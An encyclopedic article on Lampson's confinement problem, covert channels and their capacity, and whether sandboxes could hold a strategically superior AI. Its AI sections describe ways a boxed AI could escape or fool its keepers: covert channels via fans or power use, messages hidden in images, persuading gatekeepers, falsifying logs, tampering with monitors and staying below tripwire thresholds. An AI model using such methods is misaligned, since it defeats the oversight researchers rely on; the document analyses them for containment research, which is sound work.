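# The confinement problem in computer security and whether software isolation could hold a superior AI

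## What it means to confine a program

In computer security, to confine a program is to run it so that it can pass information only to its caller, the person or program that started it. Butler Lampson named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), when the untrusted programs of concern were other people's software on shared machines. The same problem later arose in artificial intelligence, where some writers propose keeping a powerful and possibly hostile AI system in an "AI box", an arrangement that restricts its contact with the world to a few controlled channels.

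For example, the owner of a small firm might use a stranger's program to calculate the tax on each salary in a confidential payroll file. The program must read the file to do this. If it miscalculates, the owner has the wrong figures as evidence, but as Lampson pointed out, there will generally be no sign if it copies the salaries to the stranger.

Cutting the program off from everything would protect the salaries, but the program could not compute the tax. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes "complete isolation", in which no information or control flows between compartments, from "confinement", in which a borrowed program has access to the data but cannot release it. The firm's owner needs confinement, which is hard to provide because the program must hold the secret and still return a result. "Isolation" on its own is the everyday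 term for any mechanism that keeps one program from reading, changing or influencing anything outside its allotted resources. It is the main means of confinement, but it is not always enough.

AI boxing would put an AI system in the tax program's place. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore's encyclopedia entry on a website for AI safety research, describes the proposal as isolating a powerful AI from the world at large "save for limited communication with its human liaison". The hope is that the isolated AI will be harmless even if it is unfriendly. The people outside may want answers to questions, or only to find out what they have built. For the second purpose, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, want a container in which researchers can safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual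 tasks) whose motives and abilities they do not yet know.

The tax program does what the stranger who wrote it planned in advance, whereas a boxed AI could itself be the adversary and could change its approach as it went. The AI's keepers fear what it might do outside the box as well as what information it might leak. Writers on AI often blur these two dangers. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats boxing, containment and confinement as synonyms, although a box could stop an AI from acting on outside machines and still let information through.

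OpenAI uses boxes of this kind. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company contains models in sandboxed environments during research, then adds alignment testing and close monitoring once staff begin to use a model internally. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it now requires stronger isolation for any job that executes code written by its models "or otherwise untrusted code", so it treats its models' code as untrusted, like a stranger's. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists incidents that illustrate the risk, including AI agents' hacks of outside websites.

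### How a computer keeps programs apart

MIT's *OS design* (2025), a set of lecture notes, starts with a computer that has no operating system, where each application drives the hardware directly. This design is efficient and flexible, but one application can hog the processor or fill the disk, and a bug can make one application write into another's memory.

Modern processors prevent this with two mechanisms. One is a division of privilege. Applications run in user mode, where they can calculate and copy data but cannot execute the instructions that control devices or rearrange memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in supervisor mode, where it can execute those instructions too.

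The other mechanism is separate memory. The processor translates each address a program uses into a location in physical memory, using a page table that the kernel maintains for that program. If a stretch of physical memory is missing from a program's page table, the program has no address for it and cannot reach it.

Privilege levels and separate memory each give little protection alone, according to lecture notes from the University of San Francisco (2026). If a system had only privilege levels, a program could read the kernel's data with an ordinary load instruction, and if it had only separate memory, a program could install its own page table, "which is the same as owning the machine". Multics, an operating system from 1965, already had eight privilege levels, nested as rings. Intel's 80286 processor offered four, of which mainstream operating systems used two.

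A program sealed in this way could only calculate. To open a file or print a line, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The program places a number identifying the request, along with the details, in registers (small storage locations in the processor) and then executes a special instruction. The processor raises the privilege level and in the same step jumps to a fixed point in the kernel, so the program cannot choose which code runs with the higher privilege. The kernel looks up the number, checks the details, carries out or refuses the request, and returns to the program at the lower privilege level.

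Much can go wrong when the kernel checks a program's requests. Suppose a program asks the kernel to read a file into memory at an address that lies in the kernel's own memory. The program can't write there itself, but the kernel can, and if it doesn't check the address, it will overwrite its own data on the program's behalf. The rule in the University of San Francisco's *User Mode II* (2026) is that the kernel "cannot trust a single bit that arrived from the caller".

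According to MIT's notes, kernel designers assume that user code is "actively malicious" and will try to break out of isolation and trick system calls into doing something stupid. They also assume that the kernel's own code is trustworthy and its developers are well-meaning and competent. Kernels still have bugs, according to the notes, and any one of them may let an attacker in. The risk is greater in Linux because its kernel is a single large program without internal isolation, so a fault in the code for one device can expose everything else. Some designers prefer a microkernel, which moves much of that code into ordinary user processes and so limits the damage.

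### Virtual machines, containers and sandboxes

Virtual machines add another kind of separation. Each virtual machine, or guest, behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system and kernel. A hypervisor is the software that runs guests on a physical machine, called the host. According to the US standards agency NIST, the hypervisor has to mediate the guests' access to the hardware and isolate them from one another while they run.

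A container is a group of processes (running programs) that has a restricted view of the operating system but shares the host's kernel with other processes. According to *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), each application is meant to see and affect only itself. "Sandbox" is the loosest of these terms and covers any restricted environment for running untrusted code, so a container or a virtual machine can serve as one.

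Two properties useful for comparing such arrangements are the trusted computing base and the attack surface. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. The definition in NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* includes firmware, the software built into devices. A component is "trusted" in this sense if the isolation depends on it, even if it is badly written. The definitions of attack surface in NIST's *attack surface* cover any point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. When the attacker is the confined program, the attack surface is the part of the trusted computing base that the program can reach with its own inputs.

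For a program in a container, the attack surface includes the host kernel's system calls. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend shrinking it by listing the calls each container may make. A virtual machine usually confines a program better, because a program that takes over the guest's kernel controls only a simulated computer and still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware to reach the host. But both arrangements rely on the processor, which remains part of the trusted computing base however carefully the software is written.

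### Leaks, escapes and permitted channels

If the firm's owner runs the tax program in a virtual machine, the salaries can still get out through a leak, an escape or a permitted channel. Each needs a different remedy.

A leak occurs when information crosses a boundary that remains intact. A full letterbox can reveal that a family is away even though every door is locked. Programs that share a processor affect one another's speed, so the tax program could work hard briefly to signal a one and idle briefly to signal a zero. The stranger's other program, running on the same machine, could time its own work and read the salaries digit by digit. Neither program would have accessed anything forbidden. Such a path is a covert channel when the sender uses it deliberately, and a side channel when a program gives information away unintentionally.

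A confined program escapes when it gains the power to act outside its boundary. The tax program would escape if a missing check in the hypervisor let it run its own code on the host, where it could read other files, make connections and perhaps interfere with whatever was watching it. Unlike a leak, which only gives somebody information, an escape gives the program new abilities, any of which may help it escape further.

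A permitted channel is an output or connection that the program is allowed to use, so the program can misuse it even if the isolation has no flaws. For example, a prisoner whose letters are all read by a censor can still spell out a message with the first letter of each line. Similarly, if the tax program is allowed to check its author's server for new tax rates, it can put the salaries into the request. The owner could forbid the connection, but then the rates would go out of date. This tradeoff is worse with an AI box. Babcock and colleagues note that keepers could limit an AI to answering a few multiple-choice questions, but that this would severely hamper its usefulness.

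The permitted channel of an AI box usually ends at a person. Confinement in Lampson's sense gives no protection there, since it allows the program to tell its caller anything. The AI might talk its keeper into opening the box. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, tested this in a role-playing game over text chat, with himself as the AI and a volunteer as the gatekeeper. Bloom and Multicore record five such games by Yudkowsky, in which the gatekeeper had to listen for at least two hours, and 26 by Justin Corwin with no time limit. Both men won many but not all of their games. The text of Yudkowsky's games is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what worked on the gatekeepers or whether it would work on trained staff with more at stake. The games do show that a gatekeeper may give way even when the only task is to refuse.

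The three failures can also combine. An AI allowed to output images could hide messages in them, which misuses a permitted channel, or craft an image that exploits a flaw in the software displaying it, which begins an escape. Babcock and colleagues raise both possibilities. Repairing every bug in a hypervisor would therefore stop escapes through the hypervisor but not messages hidden in images.

### A strategically superior adversary

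The stranger who wrote the tax program is presumably no better at computer security than the people who wrote the kernel. If he finds a flaw that they missed, somebody else will probably find it too, and the kernel's developers will repair it. A strategically superior adversary outdoes its keepers at finding flaws, planning over long periods and predicting their responses. It may know of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them. It can leave such a flaw unused for months, until using it once is enough. It can also work out what its keepers watch for and when they would switch it off, and stay below that threshold. An adversary may be superior to one team of keepers and not to another, and it need not be superhuman at anything else.

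The definition does not depend on what the adversary wants. A missing check lets the same input through whether it comes from a thief, a bored student or a program with a harmless goal. Babcock and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about an AI whose only objective is a high score at *Super Mario Brothers*. It explores everything the game allows, including bugs, which are as much a part of its world as jumping. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to the largest number that fits in its four-byte field, $2^{31}-1$, or about 2.1 billion.

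The AI could go further if the software that passes it the score converts the score to a number with more bits, as one research platform for Atari games does. It could then reach far higher scores by breaking out of the simulated console and running code on the underlying machine. This would be its second escape from a restricted environment, and each escape would have raised its score by many orders of magnitude. It would have meant no one any harm, and it might not yet have discovered that people exist. The case is imaginary, and a real system might well stall at the first step, but it would stall for lack of skill, because its goal already gives it enough reason to continue.

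An AI's motives affect how likely it is to escape. An AI with no reason to leave its box may never try, and a developer who could be sure of that would have little need for the box. Developers build one because they are unsure, and they cannot safely settle the question by experiment beforehand. Babcock and colleagues write that the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe "are not necessarily safe themselves". Developers are therefore in the same position as the kernel's designers, who assume that the program inside will try whatever it can.

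Such programs can now attempt more. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its model GPT-6 Astra, with suitable tools and access, can discover zero-days in a range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. This is the developer's own assessment, and it covers finding and exploiting flaws, not long-range planning or predicting how keepers will respond. Researchers disagree about whether any box could hold an adversary with all three abilities. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a "general consensus" among researchers that confinement is impossible to maintain, while Babcock and colleagues expected layers of ordinary mechanisms to provide considerable protection in practice. In September 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green was still weighing the two sides in *Is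 sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*

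## Lampson's confinement problem and its application to AI

Lampson wrote his three-page note at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. It describes three parties: the customer, a program with confidential data; the service, an untrusted program that the customer calls; and the service's owner, who would like to see the data. In the payroll example, the firm is the customer, the tax program is the service and the stranger is the owner. Lampson considered it largely settled that a system can stop the service from accessing anything the customer has not given it. He wanted to know how to stop the service from leaking the data it needs for its work.

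Lampson wanted a method that would prevent any program, whatever its code, from leaking while confined. The firm would then not have to read the tax program's code or know anything about the stranger. Lampson's requirement allowed for the possibility that some services that run well unconfined might fail under confinement.

### The seven leaks

Lampson numbered his examples of possible leaks from 0 to 6:

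0. The service remembers the data and hands it over when its owner next calls it.
1. The service writes the data into a permanent file in its owner's directory, and the owner collects it at leisure.
2. The service creates a temporary file, as many programs must, and gives its owner access. The owner checks for the file at intervals and reads it before the service finishes and the file disappears.
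3. The service sends a message to one of its owner's processes through the system's own message facility.
4. The service encodes the data in its bill, which the owner has to receive.
5. The service opens and closes files in a pattern that its owner's program can detect through the system's file locks.
6. The service varies how much it computes and how much it uses the disk, and its owner's program observes the effect on the machine's performance.

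The firm can't simply withhold the bill, because the stranger has a right to it. Lampson estimates that restricting the bill's form can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Any whole-pound salary up to £131,071 can be written in 17 bits, so a restricted bill might still reveal a salary or two.

Lampson credited the examples of file locks and system load to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. A signal sent through system load is noisy because other programs also slow the machine. The noise slows the transmission, but with a suitable code from information theory, the service can still send data reliably as long as it has some effect on the machine, however small.

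### One bit through three files

The file-lock leak works on a system that prevents one program from reading a file while another is writing to it. Suppose the tax program may read some files of tax tables, and the stranger's own program may write to them. If either program has a file open, the other fails when it tries to open it. Each program can therefore find out whether the other has the file open, and the two can use the file as a flag, with open for "true" and closed for "false", regardless of what the file contains.

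A program sets the flag to true by opening the file and to false by closing it. If an attempt to set the flag to true fails, the program tries again, because the other program may be holding the file open briefly to test the flag. To read the flag, a program tries to open the file. If the attempt fails, the flag is true. If it succeeds, the flag is false, and the program closes the file immediately.

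With a single flag, the receiver couldn't tell one long "true" from several in a row. Lampson therefore used three files. The file "data" holds the bit, "sendclock" signals that a bit is ready, and "receiveclock" signals that the receiver has read it. If all three files are closed at the start, the tax program sends a one as follows:

| Step | Program | What it does | data | sendclock | receiveclock |
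|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tax program | Opens data to stand for a one, then opens sendclock | open | open | closed |
| 2 | Stranger's program | Finds sendclock open, tests data, records a one, opens receiveclock | open | open | open |
| 3 | Tax program | Finds receiveclock open, closes sendclock | open | closed | open |
| 4 | Stranger's program | Finds sendclock closed, closes receiveclock | open | closed | closed |
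| 5 | Tax program | Finds receiveclock closed, goes on to the next bit | open | closed | closed |

To send a zero, the tax program would make sure the file "data" was closed before it opened the file "sendclock". Each program waits for the other at every step, so the method works whatever their speeds. Seventeen rounds would send one salary, and the tax program would only have opened and closed files it had permission to read.

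The problem is simple to fix once someone has noticed it. When another program tries to write to a file that a confined program is reading, the system can give the confined program a copy and let the write proceed. The other program then has no way to detect that the file was being read.

### Lampson's rules

Lampson sorted the leaks into three classes of channel. Storage channels are places maintained by the supervisor (his word for the core of the operating system) that the service can write to and an unconfined program can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to have, such as the bill. Covert channels are paths that nobody intended to carry information, such as the service's effect on system load. He classed file locks as storage channels because the supervisor stores their state. Later usage is looser. Purdue University's lecture notes, *Information Flow, Confinement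 & Covert Channels*, use the category "covert storage channels", so signalling through a file lock now counts as covert too.

Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning it cannot keep information within itself from one call to the next. Most systems of the time made this rule easy to enforce.

The next rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program, where a "call" is any transfer of control that the confined program causes. Together with memorylessness, this rule is enough to ensure confinement, but Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical". System calls count as calls, and the file locks show that even innocent-looking ones can leak information. A program also calls the supervisor without an explicit request, for example when it needs a piece of memory that is on disk or when its turn on the processor ends. A program could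 hardly run on a shared machine without any of these calls.

Transitivity, the more practical replacement, lets a confined program call another program, but that program must also be confined if the customer does not trust it. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it not to leak the data or help a confined program leak it.

Lampson proposed to block the remaining channels, the legitimate and covert ones, by masking, which means that the customer must determine everything the service puts into them. The firm could determine even its own bill by calculating it from prices the stranger had published, and the tax program could refuse the job if the amount was wrong. Lampson compared this to an ordinary purchase order.

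For covert channels, masking also needs a rule called enforcement, which requires the supervisor to make the program's behaviour match the customer's specification. If the firm specified two seconds of processor time and a hundred disk reads, the supervisor would slow the tax program down or add unneeded disk reads until an observer saw exactly those amounts.

These rules work only on known channels. Lampson thought a trustworthy supervisor was possible because the number of channels is "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", so the supervisor's designers could list them and block each one. But he doubted there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that his own examples covered the full range. His case therefore depends on a complete list, and he gave no way to tell whether a list is complete.

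Lampson also acknowledged that enforcement may require substantial resources. A customer willing to accept some leakage can use fewer resources by limiting the capacity of the covert channels instead. The aim is then to keep leaks slow rather than prevent them, which requires a way to measure how much information a channel can carry.

### Lipner's reply

Steven Lipner of the MITRE Corporation replied in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, presented at a symposium in 1975. He proposed closing the storage channels by enforcing a formal security policy, and suggested how to prove that an operating system enforces it. One such policy came from military computing, where each file and program has a classification. Under a rule called the star property, a program that has read information at one level cannot write to anything at a lower level. If the payroll were secret and the stranger's files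 were unclassified, the tax program could read the payroll but could not then write to the stranger's files.

Even this supposedly easy class of channel raised unexpected problems. Lipner thought that a second rule, the "high water mark", would also work. It gives any new file the highest classification that its creator has read. In an informal note written a month before the symposium, *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, Saltzer (1975) pointed out that this rule can create a channel. If other programs can detect that a file exists, whatever its classification, a confined program can send a 10-bit message by creating between 0 and 1,023 files for the receiver to count. Saltzer thought that the star property avoided this problem, but the Purdue University notes describe a related leak in systems with classification levels. If a high-level user has created a file named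 "agents", a low-level user who tries to create a file with the same name will fail, and so learn that one exists.

Timing channels were harder to close. Lipner suggested giving each program a virtual clock that advances only with the program's own activity. If the tax program slowed the stranger's program, the stranger's program could not detect the delay, because its clock would have slowed by the same amount. The weakness, according to the Purdue notes, is that users can also tell time outside the system. The stranger could sit at a terminal with a wristwatch and note when his program's results appeared.

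The scheme would also make the system less efficient. Hook (2007), in *Confinement*, quotes Lipner's conclusion that a system can close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". An anecdote on Multicians, a website about Multics, helps explain the penalty. A programmer named Bob demonstrated a channel that used page faults, the interruptions when a program needs memory that the system must first fetch from disk. It was about as fast as electronic mail for short messages. Closing it would have required extra bookkeeping and extra reads from disk. To close a similar channel that used demand for the processor, the system would have had to reserve time for the more secret programs and leave the processor idle whenever they did not use it. Shared computers save money by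 using that idle time. Hook writes in his lecture slides that the more efficiently a system shares its resources, the greater the risk of covert channels.

### The AI as the service

The philosopher David Chalmers later asked how to "leakproof" the singularity, a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) treated this as the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure confinement environment. He hoped this might delay the harm from a superintelligent AI while people benefited from its abilities.

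The threat Lampson described in 1973 applies almost unchanged to AI. His service could be any program, including an AI system that learns its behaviour from data. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) observes that such systems generally have no complete specification of what they will do, which makes them difficult to certify exhaustively. Covert channels also apply to AI. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* suggests a counterpart to memorylessness, which is to prevent an AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.

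One difference is who receives the message. The stranger supplied the tax program and knows what to listen for, whereas a boxed AI may have no accomplice outside, though it may not need one. The *Guidelines* describe how an AI might adjust its computation to shape the graphs of its power use and so send a message to someone nearby. An untrained person might then do something seemingly harmless, such as plugging in a cable, without understanding what it allows.

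### When a few bits are enough

An AI might manipulate the keeper who reads its answers, so the answers need limits. Masking would require the keepers to determine the answers, which defeats the purpose, because people consult a superior AI for answers they cannot work out themselves. The remaining option is to limit how much information the answers can carry. Yampolskiy classified levels of communication by the amount of information that passes, and proposed restricting the AI to "safe questions". In the strictest version, the AI answers a small number of yes-or-no questions, and the system securely shuffles the answers before releasing them. Ten such answers carry at most 10 bits, which leaves little room for persuasion.

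But Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on information need not limit harm. He supposes that the customer cannot calculate the bill and can only check that it looks plausible. Masking is then impossible, and the only guarantee left is a cap on how many bits the bill can carry. A low cap gives good protection if the service leaks arbitrary fragments of the data. For example, a payroll of 200 salaries at 17 bits each contains 3,400 bits, so a one-bit leak reveals almost none of it.

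Now suppose that the service and its owner can both reason and know the same things about the world. Each can work out which single fact in the data would hurt the customer most, perhaps whether the firm is about to default on a loan. They do not need the channel to agree on which fact to send, so the service can send the answer in one bit. The customer therefore suffers most of the harm even though the leak stays within the cap.

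Schroeder de Witt accepts that the older reasoning still holds if the sender is not strategic, if the two parties lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact, or if the channel can carry less than that fact requires. The last condition is often easy to arrange when harm would take many bits, as when a thief needs the whole payroll. He grants that the trick is in one sense ordinary data compression, and that other researchers already measure leaks by their value to an adversary. His new point is that the agents can themselves choose the most damaging fact. The note makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment of its own, so how often real AI systems would settle on the same fact without prior agreement has yet to be tested.

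An AI box faces a simpler version of this problem, with no colluding receiver. If the keepers ask whether a reactor design is safe and act on the answer, one false "yes" could be disastrous. No limit on the channel's capacity can prevent this unless it rules out asking the question.

### What an AI box must do besides keep secrets

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers an AI that is confined and can only answer questions, which is close to what Yampolskiy proposed. According to the paper, people would still be vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or might come to depend on the machine. The paper nevertheless considers such an AI strictly safer than one with general freedom to act, and identifies many further precautions that its keepers could add.

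Like a crafted image, plain text can affect the software that displays it. In slides on AGI containers, Babcock points out that "text isn't just text" in a terminal window, because the terminal treats certain character sequences as instructions, for example to change colours.

Lampson was concerned with what a program might reveal, but a box for an AI also has to limit what the AI can do. Teachers of computer security had already broadened his term to cover actions. The chapter *Confinement Problem* in the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science* defines the problem as preventing processes from taking "disallowed actions". An AI under test would take some of these actions inside the box, so the *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* reject disconnection from the internet as sufficient. Disconnection does not stop an AI from falsifying its test results, interfering with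 the systems that monitor it or modifying the hardware it runs on.

The container that Babcock and colleagues want for testing AGI therefore has to meet requirements that Lampson never needed. As listed in Babcock's slides, a container:

- runs only the code that the researchers want, in the places they want
- has no unexpected input or output channels
- keeps accurate logs and debugging information
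- has reliable tripwires, which are monitors that shut the AI down if they detect something suspicious
- allows researchers to reproduce a run
- allows them to reset the system securely
- isolates each test.

Of these requirements, only the ban on unexpected outputs addresses Lampson's original problem, although a secure reset partly serves the purpose of his rule that a confined program keep no memory between calls. Most of the other requirements protect the evidence researchers use to judge whether the AI is safe. Researchers who read a falsified log may conclude that a dangerous AI is safe and release it, whereas a firm that gets the wrong tax figures can check them by hand.

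Tripwires build on a passing remark by Lampson that a misbehaving program may be trapped when it tries to escape. Without them, an AI could make any number of failed attempts and keep its progress from each. The *Guidelines* distinguish technical tripwires, which watch for things like code running where it should not, from semantic ones, which would examine the AI's plans for signs of deception. In 2017 nobody could design semantic tripwires in detail because the algorithms did not yet exist. Developers may switch off either kind if they get too many false alarms.

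The keepers of an AI may also want to stop information from reaching it, whereas the firm must give the tax program its secret and only needs to stop it getting out. Among the things to withhold, the *Guidelines* list personal details about the researchers, books on psychology and salesmanship, and manuals for the software that the AI runs on. They argue that such secrecy is more practical here than it usually is in computer security because researchers control everything the AI learns from. That assumption is much less plausible now that developers train language models on vast amounts of public text, which includes a good deal of psychology and many software manuals. The *Guidelines* also recognise that this secrecy conflicts with teaching an AI what people value, because information about what people want is useful for manipulating them.

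All of these measures impose some burden, as Lampson's enforcement did, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* sorts them by how large it is. Light containment uses convenient tools such as virtual machines and firewalls, which are unlikely to hold a superintelligent AI. Medium containment adds modest costs, such as specialised hardware or outside supervisors who are tested with drills. Heavy containment includes the shuffled yes-or-no answers and running the AI entirely on encrypted data, and it must be secure against any attack that seems theoretically possible. The paper expects that developers in a competitive race would not use heavy containment, because anyone who did would fall behind.

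## Covert channels and how much they can carry

A designer who wants to limit a covert channel has to find it first, and Lampson had no systematic way to search. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer offered one, the shared resource matrix. An analyst draws up a table with a row for every attribute that programs share and a column for every operation they can request. Each cell records whether the operation reads the attribute, changes it or does both. For a small part of a file system, the table might look like this:

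| Shared attribute | Open a file | Read a file | Write to a file | Delete a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file's contents | | reads | changes | changes |
| Whether the file is open | reads, changes | | | reads |
| Free space on the disk | | | reads, changes | changes |

An operation "reads" an attribute if the attribute affects the operation's result, even if the program never receives the value. Any row that contains both words is a possible channel. The first row is ordinary communication through files, which the access rules already govern. The second is Lampson's file lock. The third is less obvious, since one program can fill the disk and cause another program's attempts to save to fail.

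The analyst next adds indirect effects. If an operation reads one attribute and changes another accordingly, a program that reads the second learns something about the first. Finally, the analyst checks each candidate by hand, asking whether the rules forbid the two programs to communicate and whether they could take turns reliably enough to send a message. For a timing channel, the receiver also needs some kind of clock, and the sender must be able to affect how long the receiver waits.

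Millen writes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that people liked this method because they could apply it with only a summary of the system's commands, though he did not recommend doing so. The rival tools traced information flow through a formal specification of the operating system, but they reported some channels that did not exist, and few programmers wanted to write the specifications. Proctor and Neumann warn in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992) that informal methods may miss some channels and that formal methods tend to miss timing channels. A matrix has rows only for the attributes the analyst thought of, so Lampson's doubt about ever having a complete list still stands.

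### A proof that missed the disk quota

Millen first learned of covert channels at the MITRE Corporation, just after proving that an experimental kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model. The model formalizes the military rules on classified files, including the star property. At a meeting, the kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, explained how a high-level program could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota, which Millen found "profoundly disturbing".

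His proof was correct. It showed that no program could read a file above its level or write to one below it, but the space left in the quota was not a file, so the rules did not apply to it. If the payroll firm's tax program used up a shared quota, the stranger's program would get an error when it tried to save a file. Otherwise, the save would succeed. The stranger would learn one bit each time, and both programs would have obeyed every rule in the model. Later "noninterference" models closed this gap in theory by requiring that nothing a high-level program does can change what a low-level one observes.

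### Storage or timing?

The standard definitions come from the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for rating secure computers. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* defines a storage channel as one in which a process directly or indirectly writes to a storage location and another process reads from it. In a timing channel, the sender changes the response time the receiver observes by varying its own use of system resources.

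A channel that Marvin Schaefer found in the 1970s fits both definitions. The disks of the time had an arm that moved across the surface, and the system served waiting requests in an order that depended on the arm's position and direction. The tax program could send the arm towards either edge of the disk. The stranger's program would then request two pieces of its own data, one on each side, and note which arrived first.

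This channel has features of both storage and timing channels. One program sets the arm's position, which is a stored value, and another detects it from the relative timing of two events. Millen recalls that John Wray, who analysed the VAX kernel described below, called it a timing channel with a storage exploitation, but adds that it may have been the other way round.

The classification matters because it suggests a defence. If a designer treats the disk arm as a timing channel and takes away the receiver's clock, the leak continues, because the receiver needs only the order of arrival, which lets it time each request against the other.

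### The capacity of a timing channel

If the tax program can make the stranger's program wait either one or two ticks of the system's clock, and the channel has no noise, we can find its capacity by counting the different messages it could send in a given time.

Let $N(T)$ be the number of messages that take exactly $T$ ticks. The last signal in such a message took either one tick or two, so the signals before it took $T-1$ ticks or $T-2$. Therefore $N(T) = N(T-1) + N(T-2)$. For a channel whose signals last $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ ticks, the same reasoning gives

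$$N(T) = \sum_i N(T - t_i).$$

For large $T$, the solution grows in proportion to $x^T$ for some number $x$. Putting $x^T$ into the equation and dividing both sides by it gives

$$\sum_i x^{-t_i} = 1.$$

Choosing one message out of $N$ conveys $\log_2 N$ bits. The capacity, in bits per tick, is therefore the value that $\log_2 N(T)/T$ approaches as $T$ grows, which is

$$C = \log_2 x.$$

Claude Shannon published this result in 1948, in the paper that founded information theory. For signals of one and two ticks, the condition is $1/x + 1/x^2 = 1$, or $x^2 = x + 1$. Its positive solution is $x = (1+\sqrt{5})/2 \approx 1.618$, so $C \approx 0.694$ bits per tick. With ticks of 10 milliseconds, the channel carries about 69 bits per second. Counting the possible messages gives the same rate. Their number follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) and reaches about $5.7 \times 10^{20}$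 after 100 ticks (one second), so choosing one of them conveys about 69 bits.

An obvious code uses the short wait for a zero and the long wait for a one. If both are equally common, a bit takes 1.5 ticks on average, so the rate is 67 bits per second. A sender can approach 69 bits per second by using the short wait about 62% of the time, and no code can do better in the long run. A capacity limit is valuable against a clever adversary because it covers codes that nobody has thought of yet. But it depends on a correct description of the channel. If the programs could also distinguish waits of half a tick, the limit would be too low.

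Noise reduces the capacity. For a yes-or-no signal that arrives wrong with probability $p$, the capacity per signal is $1 - H(p)$, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Proctor and Neumann describe a channel that carries one signal every thousand seconds and gets a quarter of them wrong. The formula gives 0.19 bits per signal. Someone who wants a single yes-or-no answer can still get it by receiving it many times and accepting the more frequent answer. They estimate that reaching 99% confidence would take about five hours.

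### The Orange Book's limits

The Defense Department published the Orange Book in August 1983 and adopted it as a department standard, with a few changes, in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*. The book's guideline on covert channels gives three rates:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel's bandwidth is "high". Many computer terminals ran at about this speed, and the guideline considers it inappropriate to call a system secure if it can leak data as fast as a common device prints it.
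- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
- Above 1 bit in 10 seconds, the system should be able to record use of the channel wherever possible, so that administrators can detect a serious leak.

The guideline tolerates slow channels because many are deeply ingrained in a system's design and hard to remove, and slowing them often slows legitimate users too. Millen describes one of the simplest remedies he had seen, a setting that made every system call take a few milliseconds longer. An administrator could use it to reduce the leak as far as desired, but doing so slowed the whole computer.

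The system's rating determined how binding the rates were. Proctor and Neumann explain that a class B1 system could have any number of covert channels. Designers of a B2 system had to look for storage channels, designers of a B3 system also had to look for timing channels, and A1, the highest class, required a formal search. Proctor and Neumann read the 1-bit limit as a requirement for these higher classes, whereas Millen insists there were only guidelines. The guideline's wording ("should", "acceptable") supports Millen.

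The rates soon looked dated. Millen points out that the figure of 100 bits per second was based on teletype terminals, and that hardware channels of thousands of bits per second later proved nearly unavoidable. He also worried about the lower limit, because a channel of one bit per second could leak a 512-bit encryption key in under nine minutes.

### The VAX kernel and fuzzy time

Digital Equipment Corporation encountered these faster channels while building a secure hypervisor, intended to earn the A1 rating, for its VAX computers. The worst used the bus, the shared path between the processors and the memory. Gray describes how it worked in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*. In each millisecond, a high-level program either flooded the bus with requests or made none, and a low-level program on another processor measured how quickly its own requests went through. The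 channel could carry 1,000 bits per second, ten times the Orange Book's "high" rate. The hypervisor's access rules could not stop it because neither program touched the other's memory.

Digital's engineers could not easily stop processors from competing for the bus, so they made it harder for the receiver to measure the effect. Their methods, which Wei-Ming Hu named "fuzzy time", added noise to every clock available to a program. A program can also tell time from other events, such as a disk finishing a task. The hypervisor therefore held back all such events and delivered them together at the next tick of a fuzzy clock, which ticked at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. It also rounded the time of day to a tenth of a second.

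The receiver could now take about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. A sender might compensate by using many levels of traffic on the bus instead of two, but the number of bits per reading grows only with the logarithm of the number of levels. To get back to 1,000 bits per second, each reading would have to carry 20 bits, so the receiver would have to distinguish about a million levels. Each processor also had its own fuzzy clock, so the sender could not tell when the receiver was taking its readings.

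Hu claimed that fuzzy time reduced the bus channel to less than ten bits per second. Gray learned from Hu and Wray that this figure came from an experiment in which Digital's team wrote a sending program and a receiving program and timed them on the real system. Gray pointed out that such a test gives only a lower bound on the channel's capacity. A better pair of programs might have been faster, yet Hu had presented the figure as an upper bound.

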